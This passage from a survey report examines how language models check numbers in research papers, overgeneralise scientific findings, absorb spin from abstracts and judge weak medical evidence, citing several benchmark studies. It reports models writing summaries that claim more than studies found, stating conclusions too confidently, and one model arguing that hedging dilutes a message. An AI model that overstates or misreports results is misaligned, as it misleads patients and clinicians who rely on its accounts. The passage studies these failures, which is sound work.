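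A later recalculation by hand found 16 errors, 14 of which the recipes had caught. In the other two, the recipe did the calculation correctly but for the wrong quantity. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence was about distinct series, and there were only 12 of those. This is the same kind of mistake as misattributing a number, except that the agent makes it in code. A separate audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught both.

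Nguyen and Bagci then tested when the check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers, with up to six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised the 24 drafts, with the same planted errors each time, under each of seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
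| Check available if the agent runs it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| No check, but some edits refused at random | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 by the auditor |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Edits blocked until the numbers pass | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in directly from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

Running the check automatically removed every planted error, but offering it to Sonnet made almost no difference. The random refusals show that the improvement did not come only from interruptions making Sonnet more careful. An automatic message worked as well as blocking and took fewer than half the turns. The message also worked when the prompt told Sonnet not to weaken the paper's headline results, even though Sonnet then had to disobey the prompt to correct an error.

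When the check was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, left about one in seven of the planted errors uncorrected and Opus left none, so the benefit of running the check automatically depends on which model writes the review. The planted errors were also easy to catch, because each affected a number that already had a working recipe. In real reviews, the recipe for an incorrect number will sometimes be faulty too.

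An LLM reviewer's score is a poor substitute for such a check. In another test, Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 recent papers and asked three Claude models for reviews. The written comments were more useful than the scores. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. With two of the models, scores differed by more than that between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. The scores were insensitive to evidence in general, since removing the experiments section and every table lowered them by only about 6 points with Opus and not at all with Haiku.

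Other writing agents keep simpler records. *ScientistOne* (2026) has its writing agent tag each number with a line of the experiment log, and 627 of 639 numbers matched their line to within 5%. That tolerance is loose enough that an efficacy of 61% could be reported as 64% and still pass. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a list of approved values that the writing agent can read but not change. The software checks each number only against values from the same experimental condition, which prevents some of the misattributions that a plain search would accept.

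### Attaching a displayed number to a record

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a method for chatbots that draw on official statistics. The method uses *structured claims*, which are database records with separate fields for what the number measures, the country or other entity, date, value and unit. For example, one record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. When the model writes that number, it must attach the record's identifier.

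The software that displays the answer then compares the two. The data provider or the developer decides how close they must be. A drug dose might have to match exactly, while a growth rate could match after rounding, and a looser rule could allow a small difference if the sentence includes "about". The software marks a number as verified if it passes, adds a warning if it fails, and leaves it unmarked if it has no identifier. The model can't add the verified mark itself, so a fluent answer full of invented figures would still look unverified.

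Whether a number passes depends on the matching rule. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database held 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69%, so the exact-match rule produced a warning for a reasonable figure. If the rule allowed rounding to whole numbers, 6% would also pass.

Solatorio proves that only a number matching its record can receive the mark, but doesn't measure how often models attach the right record. The comparison also leaves out the rest of the sentence. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the Philippine record, the number would pass, though a reader who opened the record would see that it was for the Philippines. Solatorio leaves numbers calculated from several records, such as ratios, for future work, and reviews of trials contain many of them.

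### What would work for published papers

Neither Alfaqeeh and colleagues nor Nguyen and Bagci tested reviews of published papers. Their agents had complete result files with machine-readable labels. A reviewer usually has a PDF. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) notes that authors typically provide no links from their claims to the data. The four-in-five share and the 92% precision may therefore not hold for literature reviews.

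Searching papers for a number should have the same weakness, because they also contain many numbers close together. *Kurate* (2026), which describes an extraction system, reports that 88 of 120 numerical passages in one test set of trial publications held more than one distinct number. Finding "61%" in the report of the community trial near Lima would not show whether the figure was for the first season, the second season or both.

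The three-part checker would need substantial changes to work on published papers. It ignores whole numbers, so it would skip the 13 and 32 cholera cases that the 61% depends on. It also doesn't count prose as evidence, and a published paper may contain only prose and tables. The labels would have to come from row and column headings, captions and footnotes, which are harder to read than file names.

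*ProReviewer* (2026) describes an agent that reviews manuscripts and logs its evidence. Two people checked 120 of the agent's comments and found that the log supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the manuscript. One of the two main faults was reading a number from the wrong row or column, usually in tables with merged or multi-level headings. A comment can therefore match the agent's log and still be based on a misreading of the paper. People don't fully agree on the right cells either. In *Table-Text Alignment* (2025), a second annotator marked 89% of the cells that the first had chosen as evidence for a claim, but a quarter of the cells the second marked were ones the first had not chosen.

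Recipes can work without the raw data if the paper gives enough counts. For the two Dukoral trials, with the group sizes from the Cochrane review:

- recruits: 1 − (2/710 ÷ 14/716) = 85.6%, which rounds to the reported 86%
- community, second season: 1 − (13/7,594 ÷ 32/7,403) = 60.4%, which does not round to the reported 61%

The second recipe would reject a figure that is in the trial report. The investigators may have used slightly different group sizes or measured the time each person was at risk, so the mismatch is a reason to check the figure but doesn't prove it is wrong.

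Whether a recipe passes also depends on the data it starts from. One that uses the Cochrane review's doubtful standard errors would reproduce the combined 76% and pass, while one that uses the case counts would not reproduce it and would fail.

Comparing only the final averages of two meta-analyses can hide differences in their conclusions and in the studies they included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system carry out a meta-analysis on whether LLMs are more persuasive than people. It found a small advantage for LLMs of 0.143 standard deviations, with an interval that excluded zero. The published human analysis had found 0.020, or practically nothing. The researchers consider this close agreement because the difference is under 0.20, but a reader could draw opposite conclusions from the two results. The two analyses also included partly different studies.

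Xie and colleagues built MetaRigor, which comes closer to what a review needs. It stores each value with its location in the source and the text found there, and a program checks that the link works. When several results could fit, MetaRigor leaves the question open instead of combining them. Because a working link can lead to the wrong passage, the researchers measure separately whether the link leads to real text and whether that text overlaps with the evidence people had marked. MetaRigor's F1 score for delivering complete results was 86% when it received the right material, and 77% when errors from earlier steps could carry through in a test on seven reviews. These results are promising, but the output still needs checking.

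*AutoForest* (2026) describes a tool that shows users an explanation of how the model found each value and lets them correct the value. The model that extracted the value also writes the explanation, so someone still has to check the value against the source paper.

Most of these difficulties would shrink if trial results were available as structured records. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) lists the essentials: each value needs its outcome, group, unit, uncertainty and exact source location, and the result of any validation belongs in a separate field. A record for the second season near Lima might look like this:

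| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Dukoral against placebo |
| Doses | Two, plus a booster |
| Population | Residents aged 2 to 65 |
| Outcome | Cholera confirmed by stool culture |
| Period | Second season only |
| Vaccine group | 13 cases among 7,594 people |
| Placebo group | 32 cases among 7,403 people |
| Reported efficacy | 61% (28% to 79%) |
| Source | Trial report, with the page and table |

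For a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, the record would need each group's average, standard deviation and size instead of its number of cases. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025), which links trial registries with papers, already stores separate measurements for each group. Someone would have to create records for trials whose results exist only in a PDF, and no later check would catch a mistake made at that step.

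With this record, the display software could verify the 61%, and a recipe could recalculate it. To catch "two doses gave 61% protection", the sentence would still have to be compared with the "doses" field. Like the citation scores, these checks would not detect that a summary had omitted the −4% from the first season. If each season had its own record, a program could at least list the results that the summary left out.

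## Do model-written summaries claim more than the studies found?

A summary can give the right number and source and still claim too much. If a drug helped teenagers for six months in one trial, "the drug works" goes beyond what the investigators found. This is *overgeneralisation*, a conclusion stated more broadly than the study's sample or design allows. Checks on citations and numbers often miss it because the claim may contain no number and the cited paper supports a narrower version of it.

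### Three ways to widen a finding

Dulaglutide is a once-weekly diabetes drug. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took one of two doses or a placebo for 26 weeks, and some also took metformin or insulin. Dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control more than the placebo did but had no effect on body mass index. The made-up sentences below overgeneralize that result in three ways.

| Change | Rewritten result | What the trial can't show |
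|---|---|---|
| Population dropped | "Dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control in people with type 2 diabetes" | Whether it works in older people |
| Past tense to general truth | "Dulaglutide improves blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes" | Whether the effect lasts beyond 26 weeks or holds in other young patients |
| Description to advice | "Doctors should prescribe dulaglutide to young people with type 2 diabetes" | Whether it is better than other drugs, or worth its cost |

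Real summaries often make several changes at once. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes a summary of this trial in which Meta's Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The model kept the population but switched to the present tense, left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added "safe". The conclusion that the paper quotes from the trial's abstract doesn't mention safety.

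### How often models do it

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and another 600 of full medical articles, or 4,900 in all. Coders then looked for three features in the results that each text reported:

- A *generic* is a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no word such as "many" and no percentage to limit it. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
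- A *present-tense generalisation* turns what the investigators observed in one sample into something true here and now.
- An *action-guiding generalisation* recommends a treatment, policy or other action.

A text counted as "generalised" if it had at least one of these. Two experts coded the texts, and Peters and Chin-Yee had a third person, who did not know which texts came from models, recode 100 of them. Agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

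Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries were generalised. The step-by-step prompt instructed the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem, and the accuracy prompt instructed it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
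| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |

In the study's best-known result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Both percentages come from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalised. The 26% is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20), and the 73% is for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20).

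Most of the broadening of claims came from generics and shifts from past to present tense. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised all 200 abstracts with the simple prompt, it introduced a generic in 51 cases and changed past tense to present in 41, but turned a description into advice in only 5. It changed present tense to past in 8.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably did overgeneralise, though far less than Llama 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee report that its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts (p = 0.064) and that ChatGPT-4.5's did (p = 0.047), but the two models generalised in almost the same number of summaries, 40 for Claude and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Neither result meets the threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis.

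Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That holds for Llama, which went from 51 to 89, and Claude, from 19 to 31 to 40, but OpenAI's models rose from 34 to 65 and then fell to 41. They suspect preference training is the cause but did not test that explanation.

### Models released since

All ten models date from early 2025 or before. The closest tests of later models measure related faults without repeating the same coding, so they can't show whether the 26% to 73% range has changed.

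In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models change how certain a finding sounds, for example by turning "may cause" into "causes". They asked models to rewrite single-sentence scientific findings as a newspaper would report them, and had another model judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
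|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. But when smaller models worked on whole abstracts, they raised the certainty of claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not checked their measure for whole abstracts against human judgements, and their annotators often disagreed with one another even on single sentences.

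Deep-research reports also claim more than their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the main conclusions of such reports from 1 to 5 against the sources they cited. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. On one set of 65 research questions, 27% and 29% of conclusions from two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more, as did 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

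One recurring pattern was what Singha Roy and colleagues call "scope expansion". For example, a report said that one family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting, when the sources showed advantages only in particular comparisons. The scores cover both whether a report expands scope and whether it hides disagreement between studies. They are also rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

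Peters and Chin-Yee advised readers to use Claude, or an older model, for summarising science. In these reports, the Claude models did worse than the GPT models. The tasks are different, but it seems unsafe to apply the advice to current models.

### Asking for accuracy

Across the models, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26) compared with the simple prompt. DeepSeek produced 87 generalised summaries with the accuracy prompt, up from 46 with the simple prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall.

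Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. The prompt also never mentions populations or tense, so a model can follow it and still write "dulaglutide improves blood-sugar control", which many readers would call accurate. This could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

More specific instructions have worked better. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites that raised or lowered the certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Of the three, only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards raising it.

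Singha Roy and colleagues tested instructions telling the model to match each claim to its evidence, with and without the full text of the cited documents. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

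The combination probably works because a model can't restore a limitation it has never read. In the ordinary reports, Luna had opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they worked from search results.

Evidence is mixed on the effect of *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty became more common at 0, and most of the additional changes were increases. Both results may be right, since the two teams measured different things, but a low temperature can't be relied on to prevent overstatement. Many chat products also don't let users change the temperature.

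### How people and models read general statements

How much a generic like "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" misleads depends on whether readers take it to be about some, most or all patients. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. They also gave the conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

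Participants rated each sentence on five-point scales. These are the differences from laypeople's ratings when the sentence was a generic:

| Group | How broadly it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

So a researcher may mean a generic fairly narrowly, while lay readers will take it more broadly. Both models interpreted it more broadly still. Peters and colleagues think this may explain why models write overly broad summaries, but rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, and the study doesn't link the two. The high ratings may also sometimes be reasonable, because a model has learned from many papers about statins, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings.

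The participants also chose the best wording for a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of those who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52% of its runs, and DeepSeek chose it in 4%. One ChatGPT-5 response included the argument that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message".

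Summarising results in the past tense may give readers only limited protection against overgeneralising. Across all groups, it lowered the rating for how broadly a conclusion applies by 0.36 points, a modest effect, and slightly raised credibility. Laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee had proposed that developers make chatbots use the past tense by default. For lay readers, naming the people studied and the length of the trial may matter more.

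### When the abstract already flatters the result

Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the paper that a model summarizes. *Spin* is wording that makes a treatment look better than the data support. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found spin in about 60% of a sample of trial abstracts whose main result was not statistically significant. In one breast-cancer trial, for instance, the new treatment did not significantly delay the disease, but the abstract concluded that it was "at least as effective" as the old one. A version without spin says that the new treatment was not more effective.

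Yun and colleagues gave 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, 30 pairs of cancer-trial abstracts. Each pair had an abstract with spin and a version that researchers had rewritten to remove it. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, they scored the version with spin 3.38 points higher. Clinicians and cancer researchers answering the same question in an earlier study scored it 0.71 points higher.

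When asked directly, the models identified spin correctly 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 97%. Even the models that scored above 80% were swayed by spin more than the experts were, so failure to recognise it doesn't explain the models' greater susceptibility.

The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level, and three of them rated the rewrites. Summaries of the abstracts with spin scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit, depending on which model did the rating. That is close to the gap for the original abstracts, so the spin carried over into the summaries, with no sign that it grew. No lay readers took part, and the models doing the rating were themselves susceptible to spin, so the effect on a patient could be a good deal smaller.

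Asking a model to look for spin before it judged the treatment cut the difference from 3.38 points to 1.14. On a larger set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, the difference without this step was 1.99 points, and the step helped less. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin for that set, and it may have removed less spin than the human editors did for the smaller set.

### Do human writers do any better?

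Scientists overgeneralise as well. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalised conclusions in 108 of their 200 original abstracts, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals but only 20 of the 100 medical ones. The four oldest models, which summarised both sets, each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of the science abstracts, where few conclusions were left to widen. Nearly all of these models' additional generalisations came from medicine, where fewer of the original abstracts had generalised.

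Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise them too. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70).

Odds are the number of texts with a feature divided by the number without it. If 20 of 100 human summaries were generalised, the odds would be 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 summaries in 100. In that example the models would generalise a little under three times as often, so the abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is too strong. The 4.85 is also an average, and the models varied widely. Converting the study's coefficients gives odds ratios of about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.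 Peters and Chin-Yee included no Claude model in this comparison.

This is still good evidence that models don't merely do what any summariser does. The Journal Watch writers did not widen the articles' conclusions significantly (an odds ratio of about 1.35, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.4), while the models widened conclusions from the same articles. We can't infer much from this about press officers and journalists, who have more reason to exaggerate. Belem and colleagues provide a rough comparison with journalists, whose news stories changed the certainty of a finding in 23.9% of cases, against 44% to 75% for the five models in their main test. The journalists may have had extra context and other aims, so the gap isn't a fair measure of skill, but it also suggests that models change findings more often than human writers do.

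Most of these changes aren't needed to keep a summary short, even if one for lay readers has to drop some detail. "Improved" is as short as "improves", and a lay reader could easily follow this: "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better on dulaglutide than on a placebo." That sentence leaves out the dose and the other drugs without claiming more than the trial found. The comparison with Journal Watch can't show whether writing for lay readers accounts for the changes, because Journal Watch's readers are doctors and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't tell the models whom to write for.

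Writing for patients seems to carry some risk of overclaiming. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unsupported claims were the most common serious fault, and summaries for patients did slightly worse on this than those for other audiences. The models also tended to present results in a favourable light.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to the study's standard for judging summaries. He argues that abstracts are short and cautious, while discussion sections interpret and extend the results, and that readers expect a summary to do some of this too. He also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear, though he calls this test anecdotal.

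Grawitch's description of abstracts may not hold in medicine. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in each section. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If that is right, a medical summary that makes stronger claims than the abstract usually makes stronger claims than the discussion too. However, these ratings come from one model, and Grawitch's point may well hold for the social sciences, which he particularly had in mind.

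His point about what the coding can detect is stronger. The coding records changes in wording, whether or not the broader claim is true. One trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, a change that would mislead few readers. In another study, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns a correlation into a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee list both examples as changes from past to present tense, so we can't tell from their percentages how many of the wider claims were also wrong.

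## Can models recognise weak evidence and say so?

A model may write an overconfident summary because it doesn't recognise that the evidence is weak, for example when it overlooks how many patients dropped out of a trial. It may also recognise the weakness but not report it, or mention it in one sentence and ignore it in the next. Better instructions about what to write may be enough to fix this second problem, but a model that can't judge evidence needs someone else's judgement to work from.

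Researchers often can't tell from the final text alone whether a model failed to recognise weak evidence or recognised it but didn't say so. To distinguish these failures, they can ask the model directly how reliable the evidence is, then check whether its wording in the text matches that rating.

### The same studies, a different conclusion

In MedEvidence, a test by Polzak and colleagues, models have to work out a Cochrane review's conclusion from the studies behind it. The 284 questions come from 100 reviews published between 2014 and April 2024. Each question is about how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another, and the model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion. The model gets the full text of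 114 of the 329 studies and the abstracts of the rest.

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models in the first version of their paper, from May 2025, and 25 in the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, none newer than 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4% correct answers (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. These percentages probably cover 250 of the 284 questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 284 gives 62.4%, but 156 out of 250 does, and the other models' scores also fit 250.

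Three clinicians who had the same material and took about ten minutes per question averaged 72%. Each answered only 20 questions, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The best models may therefore be no worse than clinicians working at that pace.

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. The better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". A doctor given "no difference" instead of "uncertain effect" would believe that two treatments work about equally well when nobody knows how they compare.

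One question was whether starting HIV treatment early affects the risk of IRIS in people with HIV and a fungal infection. IRIS is an inflammatory reaction that can occur as the immune system recovers. One of the two trials found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk, so the model answered "higher". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the confidence intervals were wide. The people diagnosing IRIS also knew which treatment each patient had received, and the diagnosis can be very subjective.

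A model can still miss weaknesses in the evidence when it has the full text. No model correctly answered a question comparing daily coronavirus tests with ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, partly because test data for staff were available from only 76% of the schools in one group and 83% in the other. DeepSeek V3 had the whole trial report but mentioned neither the uncertainty nor the missing data. It answered "no difference", using the result for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

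Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, agreed with the review, and 41% of the time when none did. They conclude that models struggle to assess the quality of evidence and to stay sceptical of results. They may be right, but these figures are weak support because DeepSeek V3 itself decided whether each study agreed with the review, by answering the question from that study alone. For a question with only one study, this is nearly the same as testing whether DeepSeek V3 gets the question right, so part of the gap comes from the labelling method. Two clinicians who repeated the labelling agreed with DeepSeek V3 74% of the time.

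A review can also correctly find an effect when none of its studies found a significant one. Three trials of bystander CPR each found no significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. Combined, they showed better survival with continuous compressions (a risk ratio of 1.21, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.46). The model that answered "no difference" had failed to combine the trials, which has little to do with scepticism. Models' scepticism is better judged from their accuracy, which rose steadily with the certainty rating that the reviewers had given.

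Prompting the model to grade the evidence did not remove this pattern. The model had to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, and grade the study using a table. It then answered the question from its own summaries. With this prompt, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. One likely reason is that the table ranks studies mainly by design. Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mostly on randomised trials, so many of the studies would have received similar grades. The form the model filled in also had no line for blinding or missing data, the reviewers' reasons for doubt in the two examples above.

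One of the questions is about the Dukoral result, and 15 of 24 models correctly answered "lower". DeepSeek V3 answered "higher" because it compared two doses with three instead of comparing the vaccine with a placebo. Its explanation did include the −4% and the 61% from the community trial near Lima, which readers need and the correct answer leaves out. But it gave the −4% as the result at two years, when it was for the first season.

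MedEvidence tests only whether a model notices when the evidence is too weak for any conclusion. It can't measure whether the model words its conclusions cautiously enough, because it counts both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower".

### Rating a trial's risk of bias

Having a model fill in the checklist that reviewers use tests recognition more directly. Cochrane's current checklist for randomised trials, RoB 2, covers five domains. In each domain the reviewer answers set questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

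In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) wrote these decision trees into a prompt and had ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o3-mini-high, rate 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews twice each. The paper came out in September 2026, but they had finished the tests by February 2025.

The table compares the model's ratings with those of the Cochrane authors. A "problem" is any rating of "some concerns" or "high risk". The last column gives the agreement between the model's two runs, corrected for chance.

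| Domain | Ratings matching Cochrane's (run 1, run 2) | Problems found (run 1, run 2) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 62%, 62% | 5 and 5 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 69%, 83% | 3 and 3 of 7 | 0.39 |
| Missing outcome data | 79%, 76% | 4 and 2 of 5 | 0.56 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 86%, 90% | 2 and 2 of 4 | 0.84 |
| Selective reporting of results | 69%, 69% | 5 and 5 of 8 | 0.85 |

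Across all five domains, the model's ratings matched those of the Cochrane reviewers 73% of the time in the first run and 76% in the second. Lai and colleagues call this moderate accuracy, which seems generous because the Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 cases "low risk", so rating every case "low risk" would have scored 79%. The model found 19 of the 31 problems in the first run, with 27 false alarms, and 17 in the second, with 21 false alarms.

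In 55 of the 74 disagreements, the model had extracted the same facts as the Cochrane reviewers but judged them differently. Its judgement often depended on particular words. If a report didn't use the term "allocation concealment", the model tended to record "some concerns", while the reviewers inferred a low risk of bias from a phrase such as "centralized randomization".

Nine of the model's ten errors in the trials' overall ratings were false alarms, partly because a problem in any one domain is enough to flag the whole trial. False alarms are acceptable if a person then checks every flagged trial, but in a review that nobody checks, they could lead readers to dismiss sound evidence.

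The Cochrane ratings are not a firm standard either. One of the 29 assessments had a typing error that affected three domains. Earlier research cited by Lai and colleagues found that people using RoB 2 often disagree, most of all about departures from the intended treatment, where the model was also least consistent. Calculated from the table's counts and the false alarms, the model's agreement with Cochrane is about 0.33 after correcting for chance. The paper gives no comparable figure for human raters, so we can't tell whether a second person would have done better. The study is also small and tests one old model.

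### The right rating with the wrong wording

Even a model that has the correct rating available may write too confidently. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested for this with 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four publicly downloadable models searched two databases of medical papers, read abstracts and wrote a structured answer that had to include a GRADE rating of how certain the evidence is. Each model answered every question three times, for a total of 780 runs.

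The models found the Cochrane review itself in 83% to 87% of the runs. They therefore mostly had to report the reviewers' rating, not work out their own. An LLM judge scored the rating and the wording separately:

- **Rating:** the GRADE level had to be within one level of the review's.
- **Wording:** the sentence about the effect had to match the review's level. High certainty called for a plain statement, moderate for "probably" or "likely", low for "may" or "might", and very low for "very uncertain".

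Models gave the wrong rating in 2% to 4% of runs and used the wrong wording in 19% to 33%, depending on the model. Of the 213 runs with wrong wording, 92% gave an acceptable rating. Most of the wrong wording was too strong. In a typical example, a model wrote that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty and the answer should have said "may make".

| Certainty of the evidence | Runs that failed on wording |
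|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

The models here handled very weak evidence well, unlike those in MedEvidence, which did worst on it, probably because the models here could usually read the reviewers' own statement that the effect was very uncertain. The models here did worst where the evidence called for a single "may", which is easy to drop when shortening a sentence. The full answer still included the rating, but anyone who read or copied only the first sentence would miss it.

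The 92% probably overstates how often a model correctly identified the certainty of the evidence but failed to express it. If a model rated low-certainty evidence as moderate and wrote "probably", it would pass on the rating and fail on the wording, even though the wording matched its own rating. The judge was also strict, and rejected "appears to" for evidence of moderate certainty. A second LLM judge gave almost the same overall failure rate for wording (27.7% of answers, against 26.3%), but both judges applied criteria that Gumus had drafted and physicians had not finished reviewing.

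To make the models judge the evidence for themselves, Gumus repeated 40 of the questions with Cochrane reviews hidden and the search limited to papers available when the reviewers searched. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from the original range (0.82 to 0.88) to a lower one (0.32 to 0.57), partly because the model ran out of steps and never answered in 43 of the 160 runs.

Of 17 failed answers examined in detail, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review and only 2 claimed too much. Without access to the review, these models seemed to lean towards lower certainty. That may have been reasonable, because a model that has read only a few abstracts has weaker evidence than a reviewer who has read every trial. The prompt also asked for a rating and the reasons for it, which MedEvidence's basic prompt did not. But 17 answers is a very small sample, most of them were each model's lowest-scoring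 answers, and another language model classified them.

The difference between the two conditions suggests checking that the model has found a recent systematic review, if one exists. When the models could search freely, 2.3% of answers failed if the model had read the review and 29.8% failed if it had never retrieved it. The models weren't randomly assigned to read the review, so harder questions may explain some of this difference.

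### A review of 102 articles

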